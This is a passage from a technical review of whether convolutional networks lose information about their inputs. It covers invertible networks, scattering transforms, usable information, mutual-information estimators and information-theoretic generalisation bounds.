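The inverse also works in practice. On ImageNet's validation images, the average reconstruction error was about three millionths of the image's norm. The network loses no information, but it compresses images geometrically by greatly shrinking most differences between them. For a typical image, Jacobsen and colleagues calculated how strongly the network responds to small changes in each of 150,528 perpendicular directions. The 1,000 strongest directions accounted for 80% of the total squared response, and the 10,000 strongest for 97%. Changes in the remaining directions barely affect the output, so a little noise would hide them.

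Classes also became easier to separate with depth. Using 100 of the ImageNet classes, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the spatial averages of each block's output. Both became more accurate in later blocks, much as in a ResNet, with the largest jump in the last three layers. At the final layer, accuracy fell noticeably only when they kept fewer than about 200 of the highest-variance directions.

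### Rebuilding images from scattering coefficients

Unlike i-RevNet, the scattering transform loses information. With suitable wavelets, the loss comes from the averaging, not the moduli. According to *Phase retrieval for wavelet transforms* (2015), the moduli probably determine the signal for most families of wavelets, but mathematicians have proved this for only a few.

Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues (2018), in *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning*, measured the effect of averaging on a 256×256 colour image. They started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its first- and second-order coefficients matched those of the image. The table also gives the ratio of coefficients to pixel values, assuming eight wavelet directions as in their ImageNet experiments.

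| Averaging window | Coefficients ÷ pixel values | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 pixels | 3.4 | Good |
| 16 pixels | 1.6 | Good |
| 32 pixels | 0.67 | Some corners and borders blurred or misplaced |
| 64 pixels | 0.25 | Some corners and borders blurred or misplaced |
| 128 pixels | 0.09 | Only some textures recognisable |

With windows of 32 and 64 pixels, the coefficients of the reconstructed images almost matched those of the originals even though the images differed. The transform had therefore lost the exact shape and position of some edges. Reconstruction quality drops at about the point where there are fewer coefficients than pixel values, but this count is only a rough guide. *Compressing the Input for CNNs with the First-Order Scattering Transform* (2018) reports effective reconstructions of complex images from first-order coefficients alone, with an 8-pixel window. With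 eight directions, that is only 25 coefficients for every 64 pixel values.

A 16-pixel window makes the coefficients nearly invariant to a one-pixel shift, but they still contain information about position. The shift changes them slightly, and the reconstruction procedure uses these small changes to put edges in the right places.

If the window covers the whole image, the transform is exactly invariant to shifts and loses the image's position. It sometimes loses little else. For example, Mallat reconstructed an image with only a few large wavelet coefficients almost perfectly, apart from its position. He explains that a modulus can bring two nonzero coefficients, such as 5 and −5, closer together, but never changes the distance between a coefficient and zero. An image whose coefficients are mostly zero therefore stays further from other images after the modulus.

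### Two recodings that lose nothing

Suppose each image shows one of four classes of object at one of 16 positions, with all 64 images equally likely. An invertible map could turn each image into two numbers, one for the class and one for the position. This representation keeps all 6 bits of information about the image, including 4 bits about position, the maximum that Achille and Soatto's bound allows. But the output of a classifier that uses only the class number is invariant to position, even though the full representation is not.

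Now suppose someone scrambles the pixels of every image with a strong cipher and keeps the key secret. The scrambling is also invertible, so the new representation has the same 6 bits about the image and the same 2 bits about the class. With only 64 images, a classifier could memorise a table of the scrambled versions. With realistic photographs, no table could cover every image, and a classifier without the key would do no better than guessing on new ones. (The blocks of i-RevNet closely resemble the Feistel design used in many ciphers, so the same structure can either separate classes or hide them.)

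The two representations occupy the same point in the information plane, but classification is trivial from one and practically impossible from the other. Classification depends on which information the later layers can use.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this idea into a quantity. They first choose a family $\mathcal V$ of decoders, such as all linear classifiers. Each decoder $f$ assigns probabilities to the possible labels, and the family must allow decoders that ignore the representation. The uncertainty that remains with the best decoder in the family is

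$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid T)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[T](Y)\big].$$

If $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the same quantity for decoders that receive no input, the usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is

$$I_{\mathcal V}(T\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid T).$$

If the family contains every possible decoder, this quantity equals the mutual information. With a smaller family, processing the input can increase this quantity. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are independent random bits and the label is 1 exactly when they differ. The table gives the information in bits when the decoders are linear classifiers.

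| What the layer outputs | $I(X;T)$ | $I(Y;T)$ | Usable information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a$ and $b$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $a$, and whether $a$ and $b$ differ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Whether $a$ and $b$ differ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The step from the first row to the second is invertible, so it loses no information, but it raises the usable information from 0 to 1 bit. Discarding $a$ as well, as in the third row, doesn't increase it further. By the data processing inequality, the usable information in a layer still can't exceed the mutual information between the image and the label, as long as the family allows any fixed guess.

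The accuracy of linear classifiers on i-RevNet suggests that its usable information grows with depth while its total information stays the same. The phase-collapse networks of Guth, Zarka and Mallat also fit this description, since they were most accurate when they computed the moduli but kept the phases too.

Usable information is also much easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that if the decoders are simple enough, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ examples, even for high-dimensional representations.

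But its value depends on the choice of decoders. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several fields use the concept of representation, makes the same point about any claim that information is in a usable format. Linear decoders are the usual choice, and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that they can extract little from a representation that encodes the label in a highly nonlinear way. For an early layer of a CNN, the actual decoder is the rest of the network, which can use far more information than a linear classifier can. Low linear accuracy in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the network can't use the information there.

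### Ignoring changes that alter the class

A classifier can also ignore too much. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied this using a network that is invertible all the way to its output. On ImageNet, the classifier uses 1,000 of the network's output numbers as class scores and ignores the rest. The network's accuracy was 70.5%, about the same as ResNet-18's.

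They combined the class scores of one image with the unused outputs of another and ran the network backwards. The results looked like the second image but had exactly the class scores of the first. They also produced approximate matches for an ordinary ResNet-152, by adjusting one image until its scores were close to those of another. Any network that reduces an image to 1,000 scores must give many images the same scores, but it is surprising that these include recognisable images of other classes.

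The invertible network kept the information it did not use for classification. A separate classifier trained on the unused numbers was even more accurate than the one that used the class scores. Training had put enough information about the class into the scores, but had also left much of it in the other numbers. Cross-entropy, the standard training objective, rewards accurate scores but has no term that discourages this duplication.

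To find out when this matters, Jacobsen and colleagues altered the MNIST training digits by adding a clue that revealed the class. In one version, the clue was the position of a single added pixel, and in the other, it was the background texture. For the test, they removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random. They also tried a modified objective, which trains a second classifier to predict the label from the unused numbers and trains the network to make that classifier fail. All the networks had training errors below 1%. The table gives their test errors in percent.

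| Network and objective | Pixel removed | Textures randomised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| Invertible network, modified objective | 34.7 | 60.0 |

The modified objective helped because it pushed the network to use every cue to the class, but the errors remained high.

Requiring minimality would not have prevented this failure. On the training images, a representation that encodes the class based on the pixel and one that encodes it based on the digit's shape are both sufficient and minimal, with about 3.3 bits each. Their outputs are identical on every training image and differ only when the pixel and the shape indicate different classes, so measuring mutual information on the training distribution cannot distinguish them.

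Making a network more stable can worsen the problem. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied classifiers trained to give the same answer under any image change up to a certain size. These classifiers were more likely than ordinary ones to miss changes that altered the true class. Some of those changes were within the size limit, so giving the same answer, as the training required, was wrong.

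## Information loss measured in convolutional networks

i-RevNet shows that a CNN can classify photographs well without losing information in its convolutional layers. Ordinary CNNs might still lose a great deal during training. Researchers have tried to measure this loss with several estimators, and the main difficulty is the size of the layers.

### Every image in its own cell

Li and Liu (2019), in *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied binning to small CNNs trained on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They joined all the channels of a layer into one list of numbers, used bins of width 0.67, and counted how often two of their 10,000 images fell into the same cell. Images almost never shared a cell, so the estimate of $I(X;T)$ in every convolutional layer stayed at $\log_2 10{,}000\approx13.3$ bits throughout training, the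 most that 10,000 images allow. Even networks with one channel per layer gave this result. The estimate changed only in the output layer, where it increased.

Li and Liu conclude that these CNNs have no compression phase, even with tanh neurons. Their results don't fully support this, because an estimate at its ceiling can fall only if different images land in exactly the same cell. Wider bins don't solve the problem, since even with two bins per neuron, a layer of 1,000 neurons has about $10^{301}$ cells. Geiger reports that Goldfeld and colleagues used two bins per neuron in a tanh CNN and found values close to the ceiling in every layer. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* makes the true mutual information finite by using neurons with discrete outputs, but it studies toy examples. A large convolutional layer of such neurons would also give nearly every image its own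 pattern.

According to Geiger, convolutional layers behave like invertible functions on the dataset throughout training. This means only that no two images in the dataset produce the same output, which is also true of nearly any layer with random filters.

### Entropy from a matrix of similarities

Yu, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks with Information Theory*, replaced the bins with an estimator based on similarities between images. It is a matrix version of Rényi entropy, a family of measures that includes Shannon's entropy as a limiting case. For a batch of $n$ images with layer outputs $t_1,\dots,t_n$, the calculation has four steps:

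1. Compute the similarity of every pair, $K_{ij}=e^{-\|t_i-t_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}$. It is 1 for identical outputs and close to 0 for outputs much further apart than the kernel width $\sigma$.
2. Divide the matrix by $n$ to get $A=K/n$, whose diagonal adds up to 1.
3. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $A$. They are never negative and add up to 1, as probabilities do.
4. Compute the entropy $S_\alpha(A)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2\sum_i\lambda_i^\alpha$.

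As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the last formula becomes $-\sum_i\lambda_i\log_2\lambda_i$, which is Shannon's formula applied to the eigenvalues. Yu and colleagues used $\alpha=1.01$.

With two images of similarity $k$,

$$A=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&k\\k&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and the eigenvalues are $(1+k)/2$ and $(1-k)/2$. If $k=0.6$, they are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.72 bits.

To estimate mutual information, the method also computes a joint entropy from the entry-by-entry product of the input's matrix and the layer's matrix, rescaled so that its diagonal again adds up to 1. The estimate of $I(X;T)$ is the input's entropy plus the layer's entropy minus the joint entropy. In the table, the two input images have a similarity of 0.5, so the input's entropy is 0.81 bits.

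| Similarity in the layer | Layer entropy | Joint entropy | Estimate of $I(X;T)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

The layer still gives the two images different outputs at a similarity of 0.9, so the lower estimate reflects geometric compression, as a lower estimate from binning can. The estimate also cannot exceed $\log_2 n$ bits for a batch of $n$ images, which is 7 bits for the batches of 128 that Yu and colleagues used.

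### LeNet-type networks

Yu and colleagues trained small networks with two convolutional layers, modelled on LeNet-5, LeCun's network for recognising digits. They computed one similarity matrix per channel and multiplied the matrices together. For the kernel width they used Silverman's rule, $\sigma=h\,n^{-1/(4+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $h$ is a constant chosen by experiment. With $h=5$, $n=128$ and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the rule gives 4.97. With so many dimensions the width is always close to $h$, so it depends almost entirely on the value chosen for $h$.

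The estimated information about the input mostly decreased from layer to layer, as the data processing inequality requires. During training, the estimates for both input and label rose quickly and then levelled off. There was no compression phase, even with sigmoid neurons, which saturate at both ends as tanh neurons do.

A compression phase did appear when Yu and colleagues plotted a different quantity. For each pair of channels $T^i$ and $T^j$, they calculated

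$$2I(X;T^i,T^j)-I(X;T^i)-I(X;T^j),$$

which leaves out information that both channels share, and averaged it over all pairs. But this quantity can fall without the layer losing anything. If two channels start with 3 bits each about different things, it equals 6 bits. If each channel later carries the same 6 bits, the pair still has 6 bits in total, but the quantity is zero.

Yu and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed more because of their estimators than their activation functions. They recommend checking that an estimator satisfies the data processing inequality before using it. The check is sensible but easy to pass, since Li and Liu's constant estimates in the convolutional layers satisfy the inequality.

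Their own estimator also reaches a ceiling as channels are added. On Fruits 360, a set of fruit photographs, 6, 12 and 16 filters in the first three layers were enough to reach the maximum of 4.73 bits. The problem is worse in VGG-16, a 16-layer CNN with up to 512 channels per layer. If two images have a similarity of 0.99 in every channel, the product is 0.94 for 6 channels but 0.006 for 512. Nearly all pairs then look unrelated, every eigenvalue is close to $1/n$, and the entropy is close to $\log_2 n$ whatever the network has learned. Yu and colleagues noticed this saturation in the early layers of VGG-16, although they report that the data processing inequality still held there. *Convergence Behavior of DNNs with Mutual-Information-Based Regularization* (2020) applied the same estimator to VGG-16 and found that the inequality did not hold.

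### VGG-16 with one kernel per layer

*Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Tensor Kernels and Matrix-Based Entropy* (Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues, 2023) computes a single similarity from all the channels of a layer. If every channel has the same kernel width, this is mathematically identical to multiplying the channels' separate similarity matrices, because the squared distances in the exponents add up. Apart from avoiding rounding errors, the improvement must therefore come from choosing a width that suits the whole layer.

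They choose this width with the help of the labels. An ideal label matrix has a 1 for every pair of images in the same class and a 0 for every other pair. For each batch of 100 images, they try many widths between 0.1 and 10 times the average distance between outputs. They keep the one whose similarity matrix $K$ best matches the label matrix $K_y$, as measured by

$$\frac{\langle K,K_y\rangle}{\|K\|\,\|K_y\|},$$

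which is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. A moving average then smooths the width across batches. The input's kernel width is fixed at 8.

On 100-dimensional Gaussian data, the estimates correlated at about 0.99 with the exact mutual information but did not match its values. The method can therefore follow a trend in simple data without giving a reliable number of bits.

In VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, several layers' information about the input rose and then fell when measured on training images. When measured on test images, it fell only in the output layer. Accuracy was about 100% on the training images and 90% on the test images, so a plausible reason is that the network clusters images it has already fitted more tightly than it clusters new ones. In a small CNN trained on MNIST, the information measured in the hidden layers hardly changed.

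Clustering is a likely explanation for the falls because of how the method sets the width. If a layer pulls each of ten equally common classes into a tight cluster, the best width makes images look identical within a class and unrelated across classes. The layer's entropy is then $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits, even if every image still has its own output.

The estimates also violated the data processing inequality in two ways. First, the estimated information about the input increased between one pair of consecutive layers in VGG-16. In an earlier version of the work, *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy* (2019), Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues note that the differences between early layers were small, so this test is least informative there. Second, Geiger points out that the output layer's estimated information about the label was sometimes larger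 than its estimated information about the input. This is impossible for the true values, because the network learns about the label only through the image, but it can happen with the estimates because the input and the label have kernels of different widths.

*Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025) also reports that the estimated entropy of VGG-16's layers rises and then falls over 1,000 epochs of training on CIFAR-10. It interprets the fall as the removal of redundant information, but because VGG-16 is deterministic, the fall could also reflect a change in the geometry of the layers' outputs.

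### Neural estimators and a ResNet

Another approach trains a second network to do the estimating. The method known as MINE trains a network $f$ to give high scores to true pairs of an image and its layer output, and low scores to shuffled pairs. The scores give a lower bound in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

$$I(X;T)\ge\mathbb E_{\text{true}}[f]-\log\mathbb E_{\text{shuffled}}[e^{f}].$$

According to Geiger, *Convergence Behavior of DNNs with Mutual-Information-Based Regularization* used MINE on VGG-16 and found compression in the deep layers from the first epoch, but little or none in the early layers. By the end of training, the last four layers appeared to have more information about the label than about the input, which is impossible for the true mutual information values. MINE is known to give poor estimates when the true mutual information is infinite.

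Darlow and Storkey (2020), in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, measured how well a generative model could rebuild an image from a layer's output. Their model, PixelCNN++, predicts an image pixel by pixel from the pixels before it and the layer's output. If it assigns the correct image a probability $q(X\mid T)$, then

$$I(X;T)\ge H(X)+\mathbb E[\log q(X\mid T)].$$

The entropy of the images, $H(X)$, is unknown but constant, so changes in the last term show how the bound changes during training. Darlow and Storkey used CINIC-10, which contains 270,000 small photographs, and split it into three equal parts to train the ResNet, train the decoders and measure the result.

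The bound rose for roughly the first ten epochs and then fell until epoch 200, by 267 nats at the end of the ResNet's second stage, 120 at the end of the third and 67 after the final pooling. Without input from the ResNet, PixelCNN++ used 3.58 bits per colour value to describe an image, or about 11,000 bits for the whole image. The falls are about 3.5%, 1.6% and 0.9% of that total.

The bound can also fall because the image has become harder for this decoder to rebuild. The decoders had not fully converged after 250 epochs, which took about 15 days per decoder on one graphics card. Darlow and Storkey accept that they are essentially measuring usable information. They also trained the ResNet as an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its input, and the bound again rose and then fell. An autoencoder has no irrelevant information to discard, so such a fall isn't enough to show that a network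 is discarding information its task doesn't need. Darlow and Storkey suggest that the autoencoder may learn a representation that is easier to decode.

The generated images are more informative than the totals because they show what changed. Images rebuilt from the third stage at epoch 10 kept the original background colours. At epoch 200 the colours of cars and skies varied, but the objects remained recognisable. Some irrelevant detail survived, such as the trees behind a truck. The second stage had the largest fall in nats, but its reconstructions changed mainly in hue and kept their structure.

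The table compares how the estimated information about the input changed in these studies.

| Study | Network and data | Estimator | Change during training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and Liu | Small CNNs, MNIST | Binning | None in convolutional layers |
| Yu and colleagues | LeNet type, MNIST | One kernel per channel | Rise only |
| Wickstrøm and colleagues | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | One kernel per layer | Rise, then fall in several layers (training images) |
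| *Convergence Behavior* | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | MINE | Fall in deep layers from the start |
| Darlow and Storkey | ResNet, CINIC-10 | PixelCNN++ | Rise, then fall, largest in the earliest of three layers |

Both VGG-16 studies found compression in deep layers, but at different points in training. In a different architecture, Darlow and Storkey found more compression in an earlier layer than in later ones. Noshad and colleagues found compression in a small CNN using hashing, whereas Wickstrøm and colleagues found almost no change in the hidden layers of a similar network. Geiger also describes experiments by Kirsch and colleagues on a ResNet-18 with built-in Gaussian noise. It had a separate compression phase when the training objective included a mild penalty that favoured small or clustered outputs, and apparently none without the penalty. These studies don't establish that ordinary training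 makes CNNs lose information about their input.

### Rebuilding the input of a single layer

In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (October 2026), Max Spiridonov, Alireza Rahmansetayesh and Pierre Baldi study one layer at a time. They measure how well a decoder can use a layer's output at one position to rebuild the patch of input that the layer's filters read there. For a 3×3 layer with 512 input and 512 output channels, the decoder must rebuild 4,608 numbers from 512. The size of this problem doesn't depend on the size of the feature map, so the method works on large networks.

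Their main decoder is linear, which gives an exact least-squares solution. The score, called recoverability, is

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the patches}}.$$

The score is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 if the decoder does no better than guessing the average patch. The researchers fitted each decoder on patches from 40,000 ImageNet images and tested it on patches from 8,000 others. They applied this method to nine pretrained CNNs. At each layer, they compared the trained filters with random filters and with filters trained specifically for reconstruction, using the same patches for all three.

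In layers with filters wider than one pixel, recoverability fell from almost perfect at the start of the network to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the end in seven of the nine networks. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last such layer. Filters trained for reconstruction did better than the other two kinds in nearly every layer, so a shortage of output channels does not fully explain the low scores.

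Depth was a less consistent predictor than what Spiridonov and colleagues call effective compression. This is the number of perpendicular directions needed to capture 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, divided by the number of output channels. Four layers of ResNet-50 each take patches of 1,152 numbers and output 128, a nominal compression of 9.

| Position in the second stage | Effective compression | Recoverability |
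| --- | --- | --- |
| First block | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second block | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third block | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth block | 7.6 | 0.38 |

The second block's patches vary in only about 450 directions, compared with about 880 for the first block's, so 128 numbers describe them better. The rank correlation between effective compression and recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across the networks with enough layers to analyse. Depth predicted recoverability even better in VGG-16 (−0.97), but poorly in ResNet-50 (−0.28) and MobileNetV2 (−0.18), which alternate between narrow and wide layers. Layers of 1×1 filters that increase the number of channels scored near 1 at any depth.

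Trained filters do not consistently recover less of a layer's input than random ones, as they should if training taught each layer to discard much of it. Spiridonov and colleagues added four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, making 13 models, and the average difference between trained and random filters ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. It was negative in 10 models, but in three of those it was smaller than 0.01, which they treat as within the method's sensitivity to the choice of decoder. Differences could be larger for particular types of layer within a network. In SqueezeNet, training raised the score by 0.167 in 1×1 layers that reduce the number of channels and lowered it by 0.130 in layers with wider filters.

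Copying one property at a time from trained filters to random ones helps explain why the net effect of training is small. The filters' singular vectors are the directions in which they respond to a patch, and the singular values are the strengths of those responses. Copying the trained directions raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 models. Copying the strengths lowered it in all 13, as did matching how often each trained unit is active. In ResNet-50 the three effects were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, and the full difference between trained and random filters was −0.003. No single property accounted for the difference in every network.

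### What a reconstruction score measures

A high score shows that a simple decoder can recover most of the variance in a patch. As with any measure of usable information, a low score doesn't show that the remaining information is lost. In layers that were real bottlenecks, larger decoders kept improving the score. The difference in score between trained and random filters was more stable, and kept its sign in 18 of 20 cases when a much larger decoder replaced the linear one.

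Even with the best possible decoder, recoverability and mutual information measure different things. Suppose a patch consists of two independent Gaussian numbers, the first with variance 100 and the second with variance 1. A layer that records only the first number, with noise of variance 25, has 1.2 bits of information about the patch and a recoverability score of 0.79. A layer that records only the second, with noise of variance 0.01, has 3.3 bits and a score of 0.01. The score depends on the share of the patch's total variance that is recovered, whereas mutual information depends on how precisely each number is known relative to its own spread.

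Spiridonov and colleagues found the same conflict in Gaussian models of patches from four layers of ResNet-18, where they could calculate both quantities exactly. In 6 of 16 comparisons, the filters with more information had the lower score. They also tested small black-and-white patches with only 512 possible patterns, adding noise to the layer's output. Across all the filters tested, the information retained had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the score from a linear decoder and 0.97 with the score from the best possible decoder. But when they compared filters trained on a task with random filters, the linear score was higher for the more informative of the two only 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This comparison is the closest to that of trained and random filters in the main experiment, so the small differences in that experiment are weak evidence about information.

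Recoverability also describes a single step, not the total loss since the image. In the last layer of VGG-16, it was 0.98 for the network trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 for the one trained on CIFAR-100. Random filters showed almost the same average difference between the two networks, so the difference comes from the layers' inputs. A layer can score close to 1 because earlier layers have already removed most of the variation. A low score can overstate the loss, because the decoder receives the output at only one position. Neighbouring filter positions cover overlapping patches, so information missing from that output may still be present in the outputs next to it.

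## Whether compression explains generalisation

The measurements so far don't establish how much information ordinary CNNs lose during training. Even a clear loss of information would explain generalisation only if it made networks better at classifying new images. Most of the theory on this question concerns the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error on new images and its error on the training images.

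### The input-compression bound

Shwartz-Ziv states the main theoretical argument for a causal link as a theorem. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $N$ training examples,

$$\text{gap}<\sqrt{\frac{2^{I(X;T)}+\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

*Bounding generalization error with input compression* (Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues, 2022) explains the formula by counting classifiers. If a learner chooses among $M$ classifiers fixed in advance, a standard result limits the gap to $\sqrt{(\ln M+\ln(1/\delta))/2N}$. The limit grows with $M$ because a larger set is more likely to contain a classifier that fits the training examples by luck. If a layer has only $k$ distinct outputs, a two-class classifier built on it assigns one of two labels to each output. There are $2^k$ ways to do this, so $\ln M$ is less than $k$.

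The last step estimates $k$. There are about $2^{H(X)}$ typical inputs, and each output of the layer groups together about $2^{H(X\mid T)}$ of them. Dividing the first number by the second gives $k\approx2^{I(X;T)}$.

With 10,000 training examples and a layer that keeps 10 bits about the input, the bound is about 0.23, so a network that makes no training errors would misclassify at most 23% of new examples. If the layer gives every training example its own code, it keeps 13.3 bits and the bound rises to about 0.71, which is worse than the 0.5 error rate of guessing at random between two classes. To reduce the bound to 0.05, the layer must keep only about 5.5 bits. Each bit that a layer drops improves the bound about as much as doubling the training set, so Shwartz-Ziv expects the last hidden layer, which is the most compressed, to give the tightest bound.

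### When training chooses the representation

The counting argument requires the layer's grouping of inputs to be independent of the training set, but in a deep network, training chooses the grouping. In *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?*, Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019) give the counterexample of an encoder that outputs the correct label for every training image and an arbitrary label for every other image. Its output has two possible values, so it carries at most 1 bit. With 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the bound would limit the gap between training and test error to 1.6 percentage points. But the training error is zero, and if the arbitrary labels are no better than coin flips, the test error is 50%.

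The argument has a second flaw, which applies even to a fixed representation. Entropy is an average, so a variable with an entropy of 1 bit can take far more than two values. Suppose one input occurs 99% of the time and the remaining 1% is spread evenly over $2^{92}$ others. The entropy is about 1 bit, and with a million examples the bound is 0.16 percentage points. A learner can memorise the rare inputs in its training set, but it will almost never see them again and has to guess on new ones, so the gap is 0.5 points, which is above the bound. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed can grow exponentially with the entropy divided by the permitted error.

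These counterexamples are artificial, and real networks might stay within the bound. Galloway and colleagues tested this on infinite collections of infinitely wide networks, for which they could calculate upper and lower limits on the information. They trained these models on two-class tasks with 250 to 2,000 images and measured them at five points during training. At their chosen confidence level, the bound should hold at least 95% of the time. The last column gives the rank correlation between the bound and the actual gap among models with no training errors.

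| Dataset | Cases within the bound (%) | Rank correlation with the gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 100 | 0.27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 0.39 |
| EuroSAT | 93.6 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.3 | 0.19 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 44.5 | 0.32 |

The bound failed most often on the two hardest datasets. It did better for accurate models and was sometimes close to the actual gap. For one CIFAR-10 model, theבound was 7.6 points and the gap was 5.6. But users can't know in advance which models will be accurate on new images, so a bound that holds mainly for those models isn't a guarantee.

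Random labels give another test, because a network can memorise them but can't generalise from them. On a EuroSAT task, Galloway and colleagues compared two models that fitted their training labels perfectly. The actual generalisation gap was 2.5 points with true labels and 50 with random ones. The bound on that gap, calculated from the lower limit on the information, rose only from 40.5 to 54.1. Memorising required more information about the input, but the increase was far too small to explain the difference between the two gaps.

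### Adding what the encoder has learned

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, repaired the theorem by adding a term for the encoder, the part of the network that computes $T$. If $\phi$ is the encoder and $S$ is the training set, their bound scales roughly as

$$\sqrt{\frac{I(X;T\mid Y)+I(\phi;S)+1}{N}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the layer's information about the input beyond what it reveals about the label. Unlike in the older bound, it enters linearly instead of as an exponent. The second term is the information that the learned encoder holds about its training set.

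The proof starts with an encoder that doesn't depend on the training data, for which the first term is enough to bound the gap. Training is likely to produce one of about $2^{I(\phi;S)}$ encoders, and requiring the bound to hold for all of them at once adds $I(\phi;S)$ to the numerator. The bound therefore no longer guarantees a small gap for the memorising encoder, because a lookup table for 10,000 images contains thousands of bits about them.

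The two terms usually change in opposite directions with depth. A deeper layer tends to keep less information about the input, but the encoder that produces it has more learned weights. Under the theorem, one can use whichever layer gives the smallest bound, which need not be the last.

Kawaguchi and colleagues also address the case where mutual information is infinite. They round a layer's outputs into bins, use the finite information of the rounded outputs, and add to the bound twice the largest change in the loss that rounding causes. Wider bins reduce the information but increase this extra term, so choosing convenient bins can't make the bound arbitrarily small. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for a small gap, and they say it isn't a necessary condition.

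They then measured the terms in 540 ResNets that varied in architecture, batch size and weight decay, each trained on a sample of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives each term's correlation with the gap in loss.

| Quantity | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input information beyond the label, averaged over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| The same, for the layer where it is smallest | 0.71 | 0.70 |
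| Information in all the weights | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Sum of both terms, for the layer where it is smallest | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The sum has the highest correlation on both measures, but its advantage in ranking the networks is only 0.01. The networks were also deterministic, so Kawaguchi and colleagues had to add noise during the analysis to estimate the first term. That term therefore partly reflects how spread out the layer's outputs are.

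### Information in the weights

An older family of bounds depends on the information that the trained weights $W$ hold about the training set $S$, rather than on the layers' outputs. *Information-Theoretic Understanding of Population Risk Improvement with Model Compression* (2019) quotes a version by Xu and Raginsky. For an error rate and $N$ training examples, this version limits the average gap to $\sqrt{I(S;W)/2N}$, with the information in nats. With 10,000 examples, it guarantees an average gap of at most 10 percentage points only if the weights hold no more than 200 nats, or about 290 bits, of information about the training set. The bound on fine-tuning distance for networks that start as scattering transforms belongs to the same family, since weights that stay near a fixed starting point can't hold much information about the training set.

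A network can have little information in its weights and a lot in a layer's outputs, or the reverse. If its layers are random and invertible, its weights contain no information about the training set, but its outputs preserve every detail of an image. The memorising encoder outputs only 1 bit but stores the whole training set in its weights. Evidence that low information in the weights helps generalisation is therefore not evidence for the information bottleneck account.

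Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) connect the two ideas in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* by showing that the encoder term in Kawaguchi's bound is at most the number of bits needed to describe the weights. To measure this description length, they divide the training set into 40 blocks. They train on the first blocks, record how many bits it takes to encode the labels of the next block using the network's predictions, add that block to the training data, and repeat. They then add up the recorded bits and subtract the number that the final network needs to encode all the training labels. The result is the prequential regret. They prove that, under a condition that can't be checked directly, the average regret is at least the information that the weights hold about the labels, given the images.

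Across 540 networks on CIFAR-10, the regret had a linear correlation of 0.92 with the gap in loss. But the network predicts each block's labels before training on that block, so the regret already includes performance on unfamiliar images, which makes a strong correlation with generalisation almost inevitable. Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on test error, but it guarantees nothing for a deterministic training procedure. It includes a term for encoding which examples were in the training set, and this term alone makes the bound allow an error on every test example, even with zero regret.

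*Requential Coding* (2026) obtains generalisation bounds for language models with billions of weights by compressing the trained models. Compressing a model doesn't require any of its layers to discard information about the input.

### Compression and accuracy can come apart

Compression in the hidden layers isn't necessary for generalisation. Saxe and colleagues' rectifier networks generalised without a measured compression phase, and *i-RevNet* classified ImageNet photographs with layers that were invertible up to the final pooling, so those layers lost no information. Compression isn't sufficient either, as the memorising encoder shows.

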